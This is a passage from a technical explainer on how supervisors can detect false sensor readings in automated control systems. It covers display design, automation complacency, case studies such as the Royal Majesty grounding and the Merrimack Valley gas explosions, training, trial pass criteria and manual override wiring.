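| Supervisory records only | 0.15 | 187 seconds | 0.78 | 39 seconds |
| Records and controller values | 0.93 | 4 seconds | 0.88 | 2 seconds |
| Both, with a check that they agree | 0.99 | 6 seconds | 1.00 | 2 seconds |

The improvement is large, and most of PASAD's gain came from access to the controllers' values. The agreement check then removed many of the remaining errors by discarding weak alarms unless the two sets of values conflicted.

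The tests were less demanding than a working plant would be. The researchers made the attacks by inserting altered values into recordings of normal operation, and used the same half-hour of normal data as the background for every attack. A perfect score over half an hour is little evidence of how many false alarms the method would raise in a day. The method also needs unencrypted messages with a stable layout, which many older plants have.

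For the tank, this comparison would detect a screen showing 2.00 m while the controller received 2.50 m. It could not detect a jammed float, because the screen and the controller would both get the same false reading.

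## Showing the comparison to the supervisor

When the alarm on the tank's comparing device sounds, the supervisor learns only that the two level readings differ by too much. With a threshold of 14.1 cm, the alarm sounds about 28 seconds after the outlet blocks. The supervisor then has a little over six minutes to decide which reading to believe and shut the inlet. How quickly they can decide depends on what else they can see and how the designer has arranged it.

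### What the display has to include

The two level readings should appear side by side, in the same units and on the same scale. The inlet valve opening that the controller has ordered should be shown in the same way next to the opening that a sensor on the valve measures. If the values are on different pages, the supervisor has to remember one while looking for the other. Leveson repeats Bainbridge's advice that operators should not have to page between displays to make a single decision.

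Each value also needs a label giving its source. "Level" is ambiguous once the tank has two gauges. The crew of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 had two heights in front of them, with no indication of which one the autothrottle was using.

The age of a value matters because a control system may sample some quantities every few seconds and others every few minutes. While the tank's water rises at half a centimetre a second, a reading taken 30 seconds ago is 15 cm below a fresh one. That difference would set off the alarm even though both gauges were working.

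The supervisor has to monitor both the controller and the water. Leveson recommends that automation display its internal state, its control actions, its assumptions about the process and any anomalies. For the tank, that means showing the mode (automatic or manual), the target, the water level the program is using and its latest command to the valve. She argues that supervisors who can see the automation making sensible corrections are also less likely to step in when they should not.

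She describes an operating-room device that lacked this information. It had a warm-up mode and a normal mode, and adjusting either of two settings returned it to warm-up. Four conditions shared two alarm messages, and the meaning of each message depended on the mode, which the device did not display.

The display should also show when someone has switched an alarm off. In a launch control system that NASA was designing, operators could silence alarms temporarily, but the screen didn't show that they had, so an operator starting the next shift would have had no way of knowing.

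### Making a stopped value look different from a steady one

Nobody anticipated that the alarm screens at the nuclear plant described earlier would freeze. The old analogue screens went blank when they failed, but the digital screens that replaced them kept showing their last picture. According to Leveson, the argument for skipping a safety analysis was that the new screens were a "like for like" replacement, which was true only while both kinds worked.

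The tank's level reading can freeze unnoticed too, because a healthy tank also gives a steady 2.00 m. One remedy is to timestamp each reading when it is measured and have the screen cross out any that is more than, say, three seconds old. A blinking dot that stops when the updates stop would be a weaker signal, because people are poor at noticing that something is missing. Leveson gives the example of the Turkish Airlines pilots, who did not notice the absence of a mode change.

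The input card should add the time to each reading when it takes the measurement. If the control program adds the time when sending a value to the screen, a program that has stopped reading its inputs could keep sending the old 2.00 m with a new time. A frozen screen cannot cross anything out, so it needs a separate timer that switches on a warning light when the screen stops refreshing. None of this reveals a jammed float, which produces a new wrong reading every second, so the supervisor still needs the second gauge or the flow meters to detect one.

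The NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions*, published in December 2025, reviews how faults in digital controls affect nuclear operators. It concludes that such faults are not uncommon, that deteriorating sensors sometimes mislead operators, and that staff must be able to detect a digital failure and move to backup systems. A first draft appeared in 2010, and the agency included the resulting guidance in the 2020 edition of its handbook for reviewing control-room displays, O'Hara and Fleger's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*. The review excludes sabotage and cyberattacks, so it does not cover replayed readings.

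### Drawing the relations between measurements

A supervisor with two level readings and two flow readings could work out which level reading is wrong, but only by doing some arithmetic under pressure. Ecological interface design is meant to remove that step by showing the physical relations between measurements as well as the measurements. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen introduced it in the early 1990s for process plants. The name comes from ecological psychology, which studies how people perceive their surroundings.

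The designer first describes the process at five levels, from its purpose down to its physical details. The tank's purpose is to hold water without overflowing. The second level is the law that the water gained equals the water entering minus the water leaving. The third is the processes of filling and draining, the fourth is the valve, pipes and other components, and the fifth is their location and condition. A conventional display, with a number beside each pipe and valve, mostly covers the lower levels. An ecological display adds a picture of the upper ones.

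For the tank, the display could show the inflow as a horizontal bar at the top and the outflow as another at the bottom, with a line joining their ends. When the flows are equal, the line is vertical and the level should be steady. When the outlet blocks, the lower bar shrinks to nothing and the line slants, meaning that the level should be rising by 30 cm a minute. Next to the bars, the display plots the last minute of readings from both gauges. The second gauge's plot climbs as expected while the controller's stays flat, so the supervisor can see that the controller's gauge does not match the flows.

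Bijsterbosch (2015), in *Ecological Interface Design*, gives two opposite predictions about how such displays will perform when a sensor fails. Operators may find the fault more easily because it breaks a relation they can see, or they may mistake a clear and convincing picture for the real state of the process. Some control theorists would avoid the question by leaving diagnosis to a program, since people overlook faulty sensors. Advocates of ecological design reply that a program can diagnose only the faults its designers anticipated.

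Both sides are partly right about the tank. The comparing device will detect a 14 cm difference more reliably than a person, but its formula doesn't account for a burst pipe overhead.

### Experiments with faulty and noisy sensors

The experiments suggest that the instruments feeding an ecological display matter at least as much as the drawing. In *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators*, Reising (1999) tested operators on a simulated pasteurisation plant, giving some an ecological display and others a conventional diagram of the equipment with digital readings. The ecological display appeared to help diagnosis when dedicated sensors measured the quantities it showed. Diagnosis became less accurate when the program derived those quantities from measurements taken elsewhere in the plant. Averaged over all conditions, neither display was better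 for diagnosis or control.

Reising and Penelope Sanderson later published a comparison of the two displays with full and with minimal instrumentation. The ecological display with full instrumentation gave the best diagnosis. With minimal instrumentation, its results fell more than the conventional diagram's. They ended up slightly worse than the diagram's, but that difference was not statistically significant.

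This can happen with the tank if the plant has no outflow meter and the drawing uses the calculated outflow from the trace table. That outflow stays at its normal value when the float is jammed and the outlet is blocked, so the two bars match, the line between them is vertical and the level is drawn as flat. The drawing is consistent, but both the outflow and the level it shows are wrong. A plant that can afford only one of a better display and an outflow meter should buy the meter.

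Noise seems to cause fewer problems than missing sensors. St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013), in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, gradually increased the noise in some of the sensors of a simulated heating and water system. At every noise level, people with the ecological display reached their targets faster than people without it, and with fewer and shorter swings around the target. But the experiment measured how well people controlled the process themselves, not how well they found faulty sensors. Noise also scatters readings around the true value, whereas a stuck sensor keeps giving the same wrong reading.

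The closest experiment to the supervisor's task comes from air traffic control. In *Ecological interface design*, Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017) gave 16 students and staff at a Dutch university a display that combined two sources of position. The aircraft symbols on the screen were placed by radar. A diagram based on the aircraft's own broadcasts showed the speeds and headings that would bring a chosen aircraft too close to another. Each neighbouring aircraft appeared in the diagram as a triangle pointing roughly towards its symbol. In the faulty runs, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 nautical miles (14 km) behind its true one, so its triangle pointed to the wrong place and the diagram showed a gap that looked safe but wasn't.

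The participants supervised a computer that offered advice on steering the aircraft and carried it out after 30 seconds unless they intervened. Three of the four pieces of advice in each faulty run were wrong. Half the participants could also click a triangle to highlight its aircraft, or point at an aircraft to highlight its triangle. In complex traffic, significantly more people with these links identified the faulty aircraft and explained the error. In simple traffic, the links did not significantly affect diagnosis, and people who had them opened more diagrams and took longer to respond when there was a fault.

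This result modestly supports making the relations explicit. Each group had only eight people, none of them a professional controller, and the improvement in diagnosis was barely statistically significant. Better diagnosis also did not lead to significantly more rejections of wrong advice. Many participants pressed "accept" because responding to the advice gave them manual control of the aircraft, so their button presses were a poor measure of what they had noticed. Only three of the eight people with the links discovered the quickest way to use them, starting from the triangles near the advised course. Two of those three rejected most of the wrong advice.

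In an earlier study by Catherine Burns, which Borst and colleagues summarise, people detected faults fastest on a display that kept the readings largely separate. They diagnosed faults fastest and most accurately on the most integrated display, although it contained no extra data. For the tank, this favours giving the supervisor both a plain indication of the difference between the gauges and a drawing that helps to explain it.

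### Always visible, on request or only as an alarm

Most supervisors look after more than one tank. Suppose this one has 40, and the comparison for each is on its own page. If opening and reading a page takes five seconds, a full round takes 200 seconds, even if the supervisor does nothing else. An outlet that blocked just after the supervisor checked its tank could go unnoticed until the water reached 3.0 m. Few people would keep up such rounds, and a stuck reading gives them no reason to open the page.

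Keeping everything in view has drawbacks too. With six values for each of 40 tanks, the supervisor would have 240 numbers to scan. Many readings that should match would differ even when nothing was wrong, because with 2 cm of noise in each gauge, two readings rounded to the nearest centimetre would match only about one time in seven.

Leveson recommends a pointer on a scale with marked limits wherever the supervisor does not need the exact figure, because trends are hard to see in changing digits. Each tank could have one pointer showing the difference between its gauges, positioned so that all 40 point straight up when the gauges agree and a tilted one stands out. She also cites research suggesting that displays that require little thought may not help operators build the knowledge they need in abnormal conditions, which is a reason to keep the full readings easy to access.

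Relying on alarms alone would save the supervisor from scanning, but people come to disbelieve alarms that are often false, and one false alarm per tank every 20 days becomes two a day across 40 tanks. Even accurate alarms can make people less attentive to what they are supposed to watch. Leveson describes a US government report, based on thousands of near-accidents, that recommended disabling the altitude alert on all but a few long-distance flights. Crews had become less aware of their altitude and more often flew past the height where they should have levelled off. These overshoots were rare in bad weather, when crews were most attentive.

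Operators seem to want the important values in view. In a study of the process industry by Swaanenburg and colleagues, which Leveson also cites, most operators found computer displays harder to use than conventional panels, especially for getting an overview. They supervised the plant largely through displays that grouped several variables and showed the measured value, target and valve position for each.

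Nuclear practice combines the three forms. The NRC requires a continuous display, convenient for the operators, from which they can readily and reliably judge the plant's safety. *Advanced Control Room Alarm System*, guidance from EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, gives an example in which the main alarms stay visible in fixed positions, other alarms go into a message list, and operators call up detailed diagrams when they need them. For the 40 tanks, the pointers would stay in view, an alarm would draw attention to any that passed its limit, and the supervisor would open the drawing of the flows to find out why.

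The second gauge's directly wired meter should also stay in view. If it is next to the control screen and has the same scale, the supervisor can compare the two readings at a glance, without relying on a network to carry both.

### The tank's display after 28 seconds

Suppose the float has jammed and the outlet has been blocked for 28 seconds. The tank's detailed display would look like this, with every reading no more than a second old.

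| Item | Display | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Level used by the controller | 2.00 m, steady | Float, through the control program |
| Level from the second gauge | 2.14 m, rising | Separate sensor and cable |
| Inflow | 0.05 cubic metres a second | Inlet flow meter |
| Outflow | 0 | Outlet flow meter |
| Inlet valve, ordered | Half open | Control program |
| Inlet valve, measured | Half open | Position sensor on the valve |
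| Controller | Automatic, target 2.0 m, no correction needed | Control program |

The valve is where the controller ordered it to be, so it is not the problem. Water is entering and none is leaving, which should raise the level by half a centimetre a second, or 14 cm in 28 seconds. The second gauge has risen by exactly that much. The controller's level is therefore wrong, and the last line shows why the controller is not responding. At this rate the tank will overflow in 372 seconds.

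If the control program had frozen instead, the controller's values would have been 28 seconds old and the screen would have crossed them out. Other combinations of readings indicate other faults, though some combinations fit more than one fault.

| Controller's level | Second gauge | Inflow | Outflow | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising slightly | Rising slightly | Falling | 0 | The outlet is blocked and the controller is closing the inlet |
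| Steady | Rising | 0.05 | 0.05 | The second gauge is drifting, or water is entering from elsewhere and the controller's reading is stuck |
| Steady | Steady | 0.05 | 0 | The outflow meter has failed, or the outlet is blocked and both gauges are stuck |

Two gauges with a shared fault can both read steady while the tank fills. If the outflow meter reads zero at the same time, a supervisor may be tempted to conclude that the meter is wrong because the two gauges agree. Leveson points out that operators who lack information will experiment to test their theories, and says designers should give them a safe way to do it.

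The safe experiment here is to switch the inlet valve to manual and close it for a minute. If the outlet is clear, both gauges will fall by about 30 cm, and the meter is at fault. If neither gauge moves, the outlet is blocked and the gauges had failed to register the rising water, but closing the inlet has stopped the rise.

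## How well people use a second source, and how to train and test them

A supervisor who can see two readings may still never compare them. In June 1995, the officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty had several independent ways to find their position, but for almost a day and a half they relied on a source that had failed.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The passenger ship *Royal Majesty* was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board when it ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, 17 nautical miles (31 km) from where its officers believed it was. No one was injured. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the position error to the GPS antenna cable, which came apart at its connection about 52 minutes after the ship left port.

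Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The estimates did not account for the wind and sea, which were pushing the ship west. The autopilot steered by these estimates because its program did not check the signal that marked them as invalid.

The receiver chirped for one second and then showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The officers knew what the letters meant and read positions off that screen every hour to plot on the chart, but all of them testified that they had not seen the letters.

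The autopilot had an alarm that compared the GPS position with its own dead-reckoned position and sounded if they differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also dead reckoning, both calculations used the same compass and speed log, so they agreed however far the ship drifted.

The officers had better sources, which the table lists.

| Independent source | What it could have shown | What the officers did |
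|---|---|---|
| Loran-C, which finds a position from land-based radio stations | The ship's true position | The second officer, on duty at the end, treated it as a backup for use only if the GPS failed |
| Depth sounder | Water much too shallow for the planned route, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding | Left its alarm at the harbour setting of 0 m instead of the usual 3 m |
| Radar | Nantucket Island | Used one radar on a 6-mile range, too short to show the island |
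| Buoys | That the ship was outside the shipping lane | Mistook one buoy for another, then reported seeing the next one although nobody had |
| Lookouts | Red lights on Nantucket, then blue and white water ahead | Acknowledged the reports and took no action |

The ship grounded about 33½ hours after the cable came apart. The NTSB says the crew missed the error for more than 34 hours, apparently counting from departure. Two officers testified that they had compared the GPS with Loran-C, and one said the two positions were about a mile apart at 5 and 6 p.m. on the last day. His figure is hard to believe, because at about 7.20 p.m. the ship passed a buoy some 15 miles from the one he took it for. The investigators concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the GPS against Loran-C.

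The crew did check the ship's position. The company required a check at least every 30 minutes but didn't specify which source to use, and the captain had the crew plot the position hourly. He also visited the bridge and looked at the chart and the radar map. But the plotted positions and the ship's position on the radar map both came from the GPS.

The investigators thought that after three and a half years of reliable service, the officers might have concluded that they didn't need a second source. Earlier GPS faults had also set off the autopilot's loud alarm, so the officers had come to expect it when the GPS failed. The second officer had learned the system in three weeks on the job, with no simulator sessions or exam, and had probably seen very few malfunctions.

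### Complacency and automation bias

Psychologists call what happened on the bridge "complacency." *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) notes that definitions vary, but that most describe a person who checks an automated system less often than they should and misses failures as a result.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence of how such complacency affects performance. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions, and had to catch any it missed. For some people the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low, while for others the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant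 routine were much worse than the others at noticing malfunctions it had missed.

The effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task. People then caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. They were evidently able to monitor, but when they had other work, as a tank supervisor nearly always does, they gave less attention to a routine that seemed to need no supervision.

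Later research mostly supports the finding and adds that more reliable automation makes complacency more likely. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the whole task by hand. A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

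Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the share fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

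These readers had the mammogram in front of them, so they did not need to find a second source. The figures show that experience reduces the bias without removing it. They cannot be used to predict how often radiologists would be misled in a hospital, because the experiment used a simulated product that was wrong in 30 per cent of the later cases.

### Airline pilots on a false glide path

People can do much better when a second source is hard to miss and they expect trouble. Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, in *A View from the Cockpit* (2020), tested 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320. Each pilot made four simulated flights of about half an hour, the first for practice and the other three each with an attack on one of the aircraft's systems.

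One attack falsified the glide path, a radio signal that guides a descending aircraft to the right part of the runway. The false signal led to a point 2.05 km further along. For a normal descent angle of three degrees, the aircraft would be too high by:

2,050 × tan 3° ≈ 107 m, or about 350 feet.

The error stayed the same all the way down, and no alarm sounded. Lights beside the runway provided a separate check. They show two red and two white to a pilot at the correct height, and four white to one who is much too high.

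All 30 pilots noticed that something was wrong. Four could see well enough to correct their height and land. The other 26 abandoned the approach at an average height of 930 feet (283 m), little more than a minute before they would have touched down. Many said that everything had seemed fine at first and that the problem became clearer once they could see the lights. Pilots could have checked their height earlier against the approach chart, which gives the heights to expect along the way, but on average they continued to below 1,000 feet.

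The pilots recovered well because they had other ways to land. For their next approach, nine used satellite navigation, eight used only the part of the landing system that gives left-right guidance, and six flew by eye. The remaining three used ground radar or another radio beacon. In fog they would have seen the lights later, if at all. Some pointed out that a false path that ended short of the runway would be more dangerous.

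The pilots had volunteered for a study of cyberattacks on aircraft, so they expected an attack but did not know what kind or when. Smith and colleagues accept that this may have made the pilots more alert than usual. Each pilot also flew without a second crew member, on two gaming computers with controls unlike an Airbus's. Of the 30 pilots, 26 said the set-up limited them at least somewhat.

### Student pilots with false GPS data

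Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, tested 30 student pilots in a simulated Cessna 172, a small propeller aircraft. In the first of three flights, false distances, times and headings drew the student towards the wrong airport. In the second, a false heading led to the wrong runway in poor visibility, and the speed display read too high. In the third, the displayed speed fell to zero shortly after take-off.

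Correct information was still available on all three flights. On the first, a map on a second screen showed the aircraft's true position, because the researchers could not falsify it. On the other two, a separate airspeed gauge and the engine instruments contradicted the false speed. But the students spent an average of 71 per cent of their viewing time on the main flight display and related figures.

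The participants took 46.7 seconds on average to respond. Beginners averaged 52 seconds, students with a private licence 47, and those with a commercial licence or instructor rating 42. The statistical test reported for this difference does not seem to fit three groups totalling 30 people, so the benefit of experience needs confirming.

The students who responded did not necessarily understand the problem. All the students seemed to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. Durieux and colleagues interpret this as a lack of awareness of false GPS signals, but the students' guess was more reasonable than that suggests. Two of the flights showed false airspeeds, and a real Cessna measures airspeed from air pressure, not GPS, so a pilot who sees an impossible airspeed should suspect the airspeed instrument.

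The researchers also looked for signs of biases, such as seeking only evidence that fits a first guess. A single analyst marked each sign as present or absent, using unvalidated codes. The researchers treat the results only as ideas for further study. They measured where the students looked by watching their eyes and using a stopwatch. The flights had no air traffic controllers or warning systems that might have helped, and a questionnaire about trust in GPS before the flights may have put the students on guard.

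### What pilots did after false alarms

The other two attacks in Smith and colleagues' study produced false alarms. One targeted the collision avoidance system, which warns of nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend if one comes too close. The attackers simulated up to ten approaching aircraft. Pilots must obey the system's instructions, and on average they followed four or five before turning it down. By the end of the flight, 15 had set it to report traffic without giving instructions, 11 had switched it off and four had left it fully on.

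Shortly before landing, the other attack set off a warning that the aircraft was about to hit the ground. Twenty pilots abandoned their first approach, and twelve eventually switched the warning system off.

These decisions were sensible in the circumstances, because the alarms were distracting and most of the pilots who switched off the ground warning were sure of their position. But a pilot with the collision system off would get no instruction to avoid a real aircraft. Leaving it on was also risky, because a sudden climb to avoid a false aircraft could bring the plane too close to a real one. Twenty-eight pilots thought the attack had made the flight less safe, and one compared the alarms to crying wolf.

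Distrust would have helped on the Royal Majesty, but distrusting equipment that works does harm. If the tank's supervisor switches off the comparing device after a run of false alarms, the controller's level reading goes unchecked again. The supervisor should be able to report a troublesome alarm and get it repaired quickly. Until it is repaired, somebody has to compare the gauges by hand.

### How often to compare the readings

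*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (2017) cites several studies that support Bainbridge's point that people cannot watch attentively for long. A short check at a fixed time requires less sustained attention. It also makes monitoring the supervisor's only task for a minute. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people did well when monitoring was their only task, though their experiment did not test scheduled checks.

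The longest safe interval between checks depends on how fast the hazard develops:

interval = (time to harm − time until the difference is visible − time to decide and act) ÷ (missed checks allowed + 1).

When the tank's outlet blocks, harm comes after 400 seconds. Suppose the supervisor would notice a difference of 20 cm, which takes 40 seconds to develop, and needs 90 seconds to decide and shut the inlet. To allow for one missed check:

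(400 − 40 − 90) ÷ 2 = 135 seconds.

That is more than 200 checks in an eight-hour shift, which nobody would keep up, so the comparing device should catch sudden blockages.

Scheduled checks suit slower faults. In the earlier example of a slight blockage with a jammed float, the water rises 18 cm an hour and overflows after about 11 hours. The two readings differ by 20 cm after 67 minutes, which leaves about ten hours to notice the difference. A check every two and a half hours would be enough even if the supervisor missed three in a row.

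The Royal Majesty's error also grew slowly, at about half a mile an hour if the drift was steady. The navigator expected the GPS and Loran-C positions to agree to within a mile, even near Bermuda. The two would have differed by two miles after about four hours, so comparing them once in each four-hour watch would have given the crew about seven chances to notice the error. The crew was already plotting the ship's position every hour.

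A rule for the tank should therefore specify the sources as well as the interval. For example, it could require the supervisor to write down the second gauge's reading, then the controller's, then the difference, and to close the inlet if the difference exceeds 20 cm. Reading the second gauge first makes it harder to copy the expected number without looking at the gauge.

### Training with false readings

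Each of the tank's gauges jams about once in 50 years, so a supervisor might never see a jam in a whole career. A trainer with a simulator can produce ten jams in a day.

People seem to learn more from experiencing a failure than from hearing about one. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on a simulated process with an automatic alarm and fault-finding aid. Some experienced missed alarms during training, while others were only told that failures might occur. The first group later checked the alarm function more carefully and overlooked fewer faults, but they were just as likely as the others to follow a wrong diagnosis.

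The 2010 review concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. In a small experiment, however, practice with one kind of failure reduced one kind of error, though trainers should not expect the benefit to carry over to other kinds.

Surprise also affects how well people respond. Smith and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which pilots struggled with a well-practised recovery from a stall when the stall came unexpectedly. They also cite research that found unpredictable and varied training helped pilots deal with surprises. If every Tuesday session features a jammed float, a supervisor who knows this will learn to expect the fault then, rather than to notice it whenever it occurs.

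Some of the airline pilots warned against teaching crews to ignore or distrust their instruments. The controller should therefore be right in some sessions. The table gives a possible set of sessions for the tank, to run in random order.

| What the trainer simulates | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The controller's reading sticks, the outlet blocks and the comparison alarm sounds | Believing the familiar reading |
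| The same fault with the comparison alarm disabled | Waiting for an alarm instead of comparing |
| The second gauge drifts while the controller's reading is correct | Automatically blaming the controller |
| Three false alarms, then a real fault | Ignoring the alarm or switching it off |
| A diagnostic program blames the wrong gauge | Accepting the diagnosis without checking the flow meters |
| An hour with no fault | Taking over for no reason |

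### Keeping manual skills

Noticing a false reading helps little if the supervisor has forgotten how to run the process. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) lists loss of manual skill among the consequences of leaving control to a computer. However, the 30 students in its experiment each did four ten-minute trials, so the experiment could not measure how skills fade over months or years.

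In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still handle the controls and scan the instruments fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the skills a supervisor needs for using a second source: keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments.

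Practice on the tank should therefore include predicting the level as well as opening and closing a valve. The trainer could cover the controller's level reading and ask the supervisor to use the second gauge and the flow meters to predict the level five minutes ahead. With 0.05 cubic metres a second entering and 0.04 leaving, the supervisor should predict a rise of 30 cm.

Running the process by hand may also keep supervisors alert once the automation is back on. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* calls it well established that occasionally returning control to the operator can prevent complacency. There is much less evidence on how often to do it. Airline pilots usually have their handling of faults reassessed once or twice a year, often in a simulator. A plant could start with monthly practice and lengthen the interval if supervisors' results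 held steady.

### Pass criteria for a trial

A plant should test whether supervisors can catch a false reading before relying on them to do so. The experiments suggest how to make the test realistic. The supervisor should have other work during the test, because people monitor well when they have nothing else to do. The fault should come after much more than 20 minutes of normal running. Supervisors should know that they will be tested at some point, but not that today's session contains a fault. The plant should score each person's response to their first fault separately from later ones, since they will be more alert after it.

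*The extended hollowed mind* (2025), a paper on how people think with AI, proposes three measures that would also suit this trial: how often people correct deliberately introduced errors, how long they take to check, and how good the evidence they consult is. The paper sets no pass marks, so the plant has to base them on its own hazards. The marks below are examples for the tank.

| What the trial measures | Example pass mark |
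|---|---|
| Time to shut the inlet after the outlet blocks | Under 300 seconds, before the water reaches 3.5 m and the protection system acts |
| Evidence the supervisor used | The second gauge and at least one flow meter |
| Finding the faulty gauge | Correct before restarting the flow, including when the second gauge is at fault |
| Response after three false alarms | Comparison alarm still on, and the real fault caught in time |
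| Behaviour with no fault | No unnecessary shutdown |

The plant also has to decide how many people must pass. If supervisors in general succeed 90 per cent of the time, the chance that 29 out of 29 will pass is:

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047, or just under 5 per cent.

A perfect result from 29 people is therefore reasonable evidence that the true rate is above 90 per cent. If one person fails, the plant needs 45 passes out of 46 for the same confidence. All 30 airline pilots noticed the false glide path, which by this measure is evidence of a success rate of at least about 90 per cent, but only for pilots expecting an attack.

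Testing three people ten times each gives weaker evidence than testing 30 people once, because one person's results tend to be alike. Most plants have too few supervisors for strong statistical evidence. If a plant has six and all of them pass, the true pass rate could still be as low as 61 per cent. Such a trial is more useful for finding problems than for proving that people are reliable, and it does not justify removing an automatic shutdown.

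When someone fails a trial, the record should show whether they never looked at the second gauge, looked but didn't believe it, or believed it but acted too late. A supervisor who never looked may need a better alarm or fewer competing tasks, while one who disbelieved a correct gauge may have seen too many false alarms from it. More training is the obvious remedy only for someone who had the right information in time but didn't know what to do with it.

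## Giving the supervisor direct control of the equipment

Once the supervisor has worked out that the controller is wrong, they still have to close the inlet valve. They usually do this from the control screen, which sends the command through the program that may be at fault. To give the supervisor another way, a designer has to decide where the manual command joins the path to the valve, which command the valve follows when two conflict, whether an override disconnects the controller or overpowers it, and how the supervisor hands control back.

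### Where the manual command joins the path

The tank's controller sends commands through an output card and a cable to an electric motor on the inlet valve. The table shows where a supervisor could act and which faults would still leave each option working.

| Where the supervisor acts | Float jammed | Program frozen | Motor without power | Valve jammed open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control screen, through the program | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
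| Panel switch wired to the motor, beyond the output card | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Handwheel on the valve | Works | Works | Works | Fails |
| Separate hand valve on the inlet pipe | Works | Works | Works | Works |

If a float jams, the supervisor can use the control screen to switch the controller to manual, which stops it acting on the false reading. The screen won't help if the program has frozen or an intruder controls it. The NRC therefore tells its reviewers that manual controls should connect downstream of any equipment that a common-cause failure could disable. A panel switch isn't downstream if its signal passes through the controller's output card, because a failed card would block the supervisor's commands as well as the controller's. An engineer can check the wiring by tracing the command path back from the valve, much as for the displayed readings.

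The handwheel needs no electricity, but an operator must be able to reach it. When a nuclear plant relies on equipment outside the control room, the NRC's reviewers consider whether operators could reach it during the accident. A handwheel directly under the tank's rim would be badly placed if the tank held hot or corrosive liquid.

Another option is a valve that a spring closes when the power goes off. The panel switch then only has to cut the power, and a power failure also leaves the inlet shut. However, every power failure interrupts the water supply.

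### Merrimack Valley: alarms but no valves

On 13 September 2018, high-pressure gas entered a low-pressure network serving homes in the Merrimack Valley, Massachusetts, causing fires and explosions that killed one person, sent 22 to hospital and damaged 131 buildings. The NTSB's *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019) describes a monitoring centre in Columbus, Ohio, whose staff could see the pressure in the network but could not operate any of its valves.

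Workers had just cut off an old cast-iron main. At a regulator station half a mile away, two regulators reduced the gas pressure from about 75 pounds per square inch to half a pound. The second regulator was a backup for the first, but both still sensed the pressure in the old main. As that pressure fell, both opened fully.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 3.57 | The monitoring centre's system records a sudden rise in pressure |
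| 4.04 | The first high-pressure alarm sounds |
| 4.06 | The controller on duty phones a technician in Massachusetts |
| 4.11 | The first emergency call reaches Lawrence, one of the three places affected |
| 4.30 | A technician hears gas rushing through the faulty station and shuts it off |
| 7.24 | Crews finish closing the valves for the whole network |

The controller reacted within two minutes, but stopping the flow through the faulty station took another 24 minutes. Technicians had 14 stations to check. Later, the company's field leader needed a police escort to get through the traffic, then had to ask the engineering department which valves would shut down the network.

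Remote valves would have shortened the release but probably would not have prevented the first fires, which began at about 4 p.m. The alarms did not identify the faulty station, so the controller would have had to work out which one it was or close all 14, cutting off thousands of homes based on two readings.

The NTSB blamed weak engineering management for the accident and listed inadequate protection against overpressure as a contributing factor. In a later presentation, it recommended protecting low-pressure gas systems against any single operator error or equipment failure. The company replaced the network with a high-pressure one that has a regulator and an overpressure device at each customer's meter. Prioritizing automatic protection seems right, because the hazard developed faster than a person in Ohio could have diagnosed it. Remote valves would still be worth having for slower faults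 and to limit the damage when automatic protection fails.

### Which command the valve follows

Suppose the tank's panel switch and its controller are both wired to the valve motor. The controller's estimate of the level is on target, so every second it sends a command to hold the valve half open. If the motor follows the latest command, the supervisor's command to close the valve lasts a second at most. The pilots of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 lost several seconds this way when the autothrottle pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

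Handwheels can have the same problem, because on many motorised valves the handwheel disengages as soon as the motor starts, to protect the person's hands. The supervisor must first turn a switch on the valve from "remote" to "local", or the controller can start the motor and move the valve again.

Designers can avoid conflicts between commands by deciding in advance which one has priority. In nuclear plants, a priority module receives commands from several systems and passes one on to the equipment. In 2020, a draft of the NRC's guidance gave the main digital system priority over its backup whenever the main system was "operable and available". Nuclear Automation Engineering, commenting on the draft, objected that a hidden fault could stop the main system from acting while it still appeared to be available, and that it would then block the backup's commands. The commenter wanted priority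 to go to whichever command led to the safe state.

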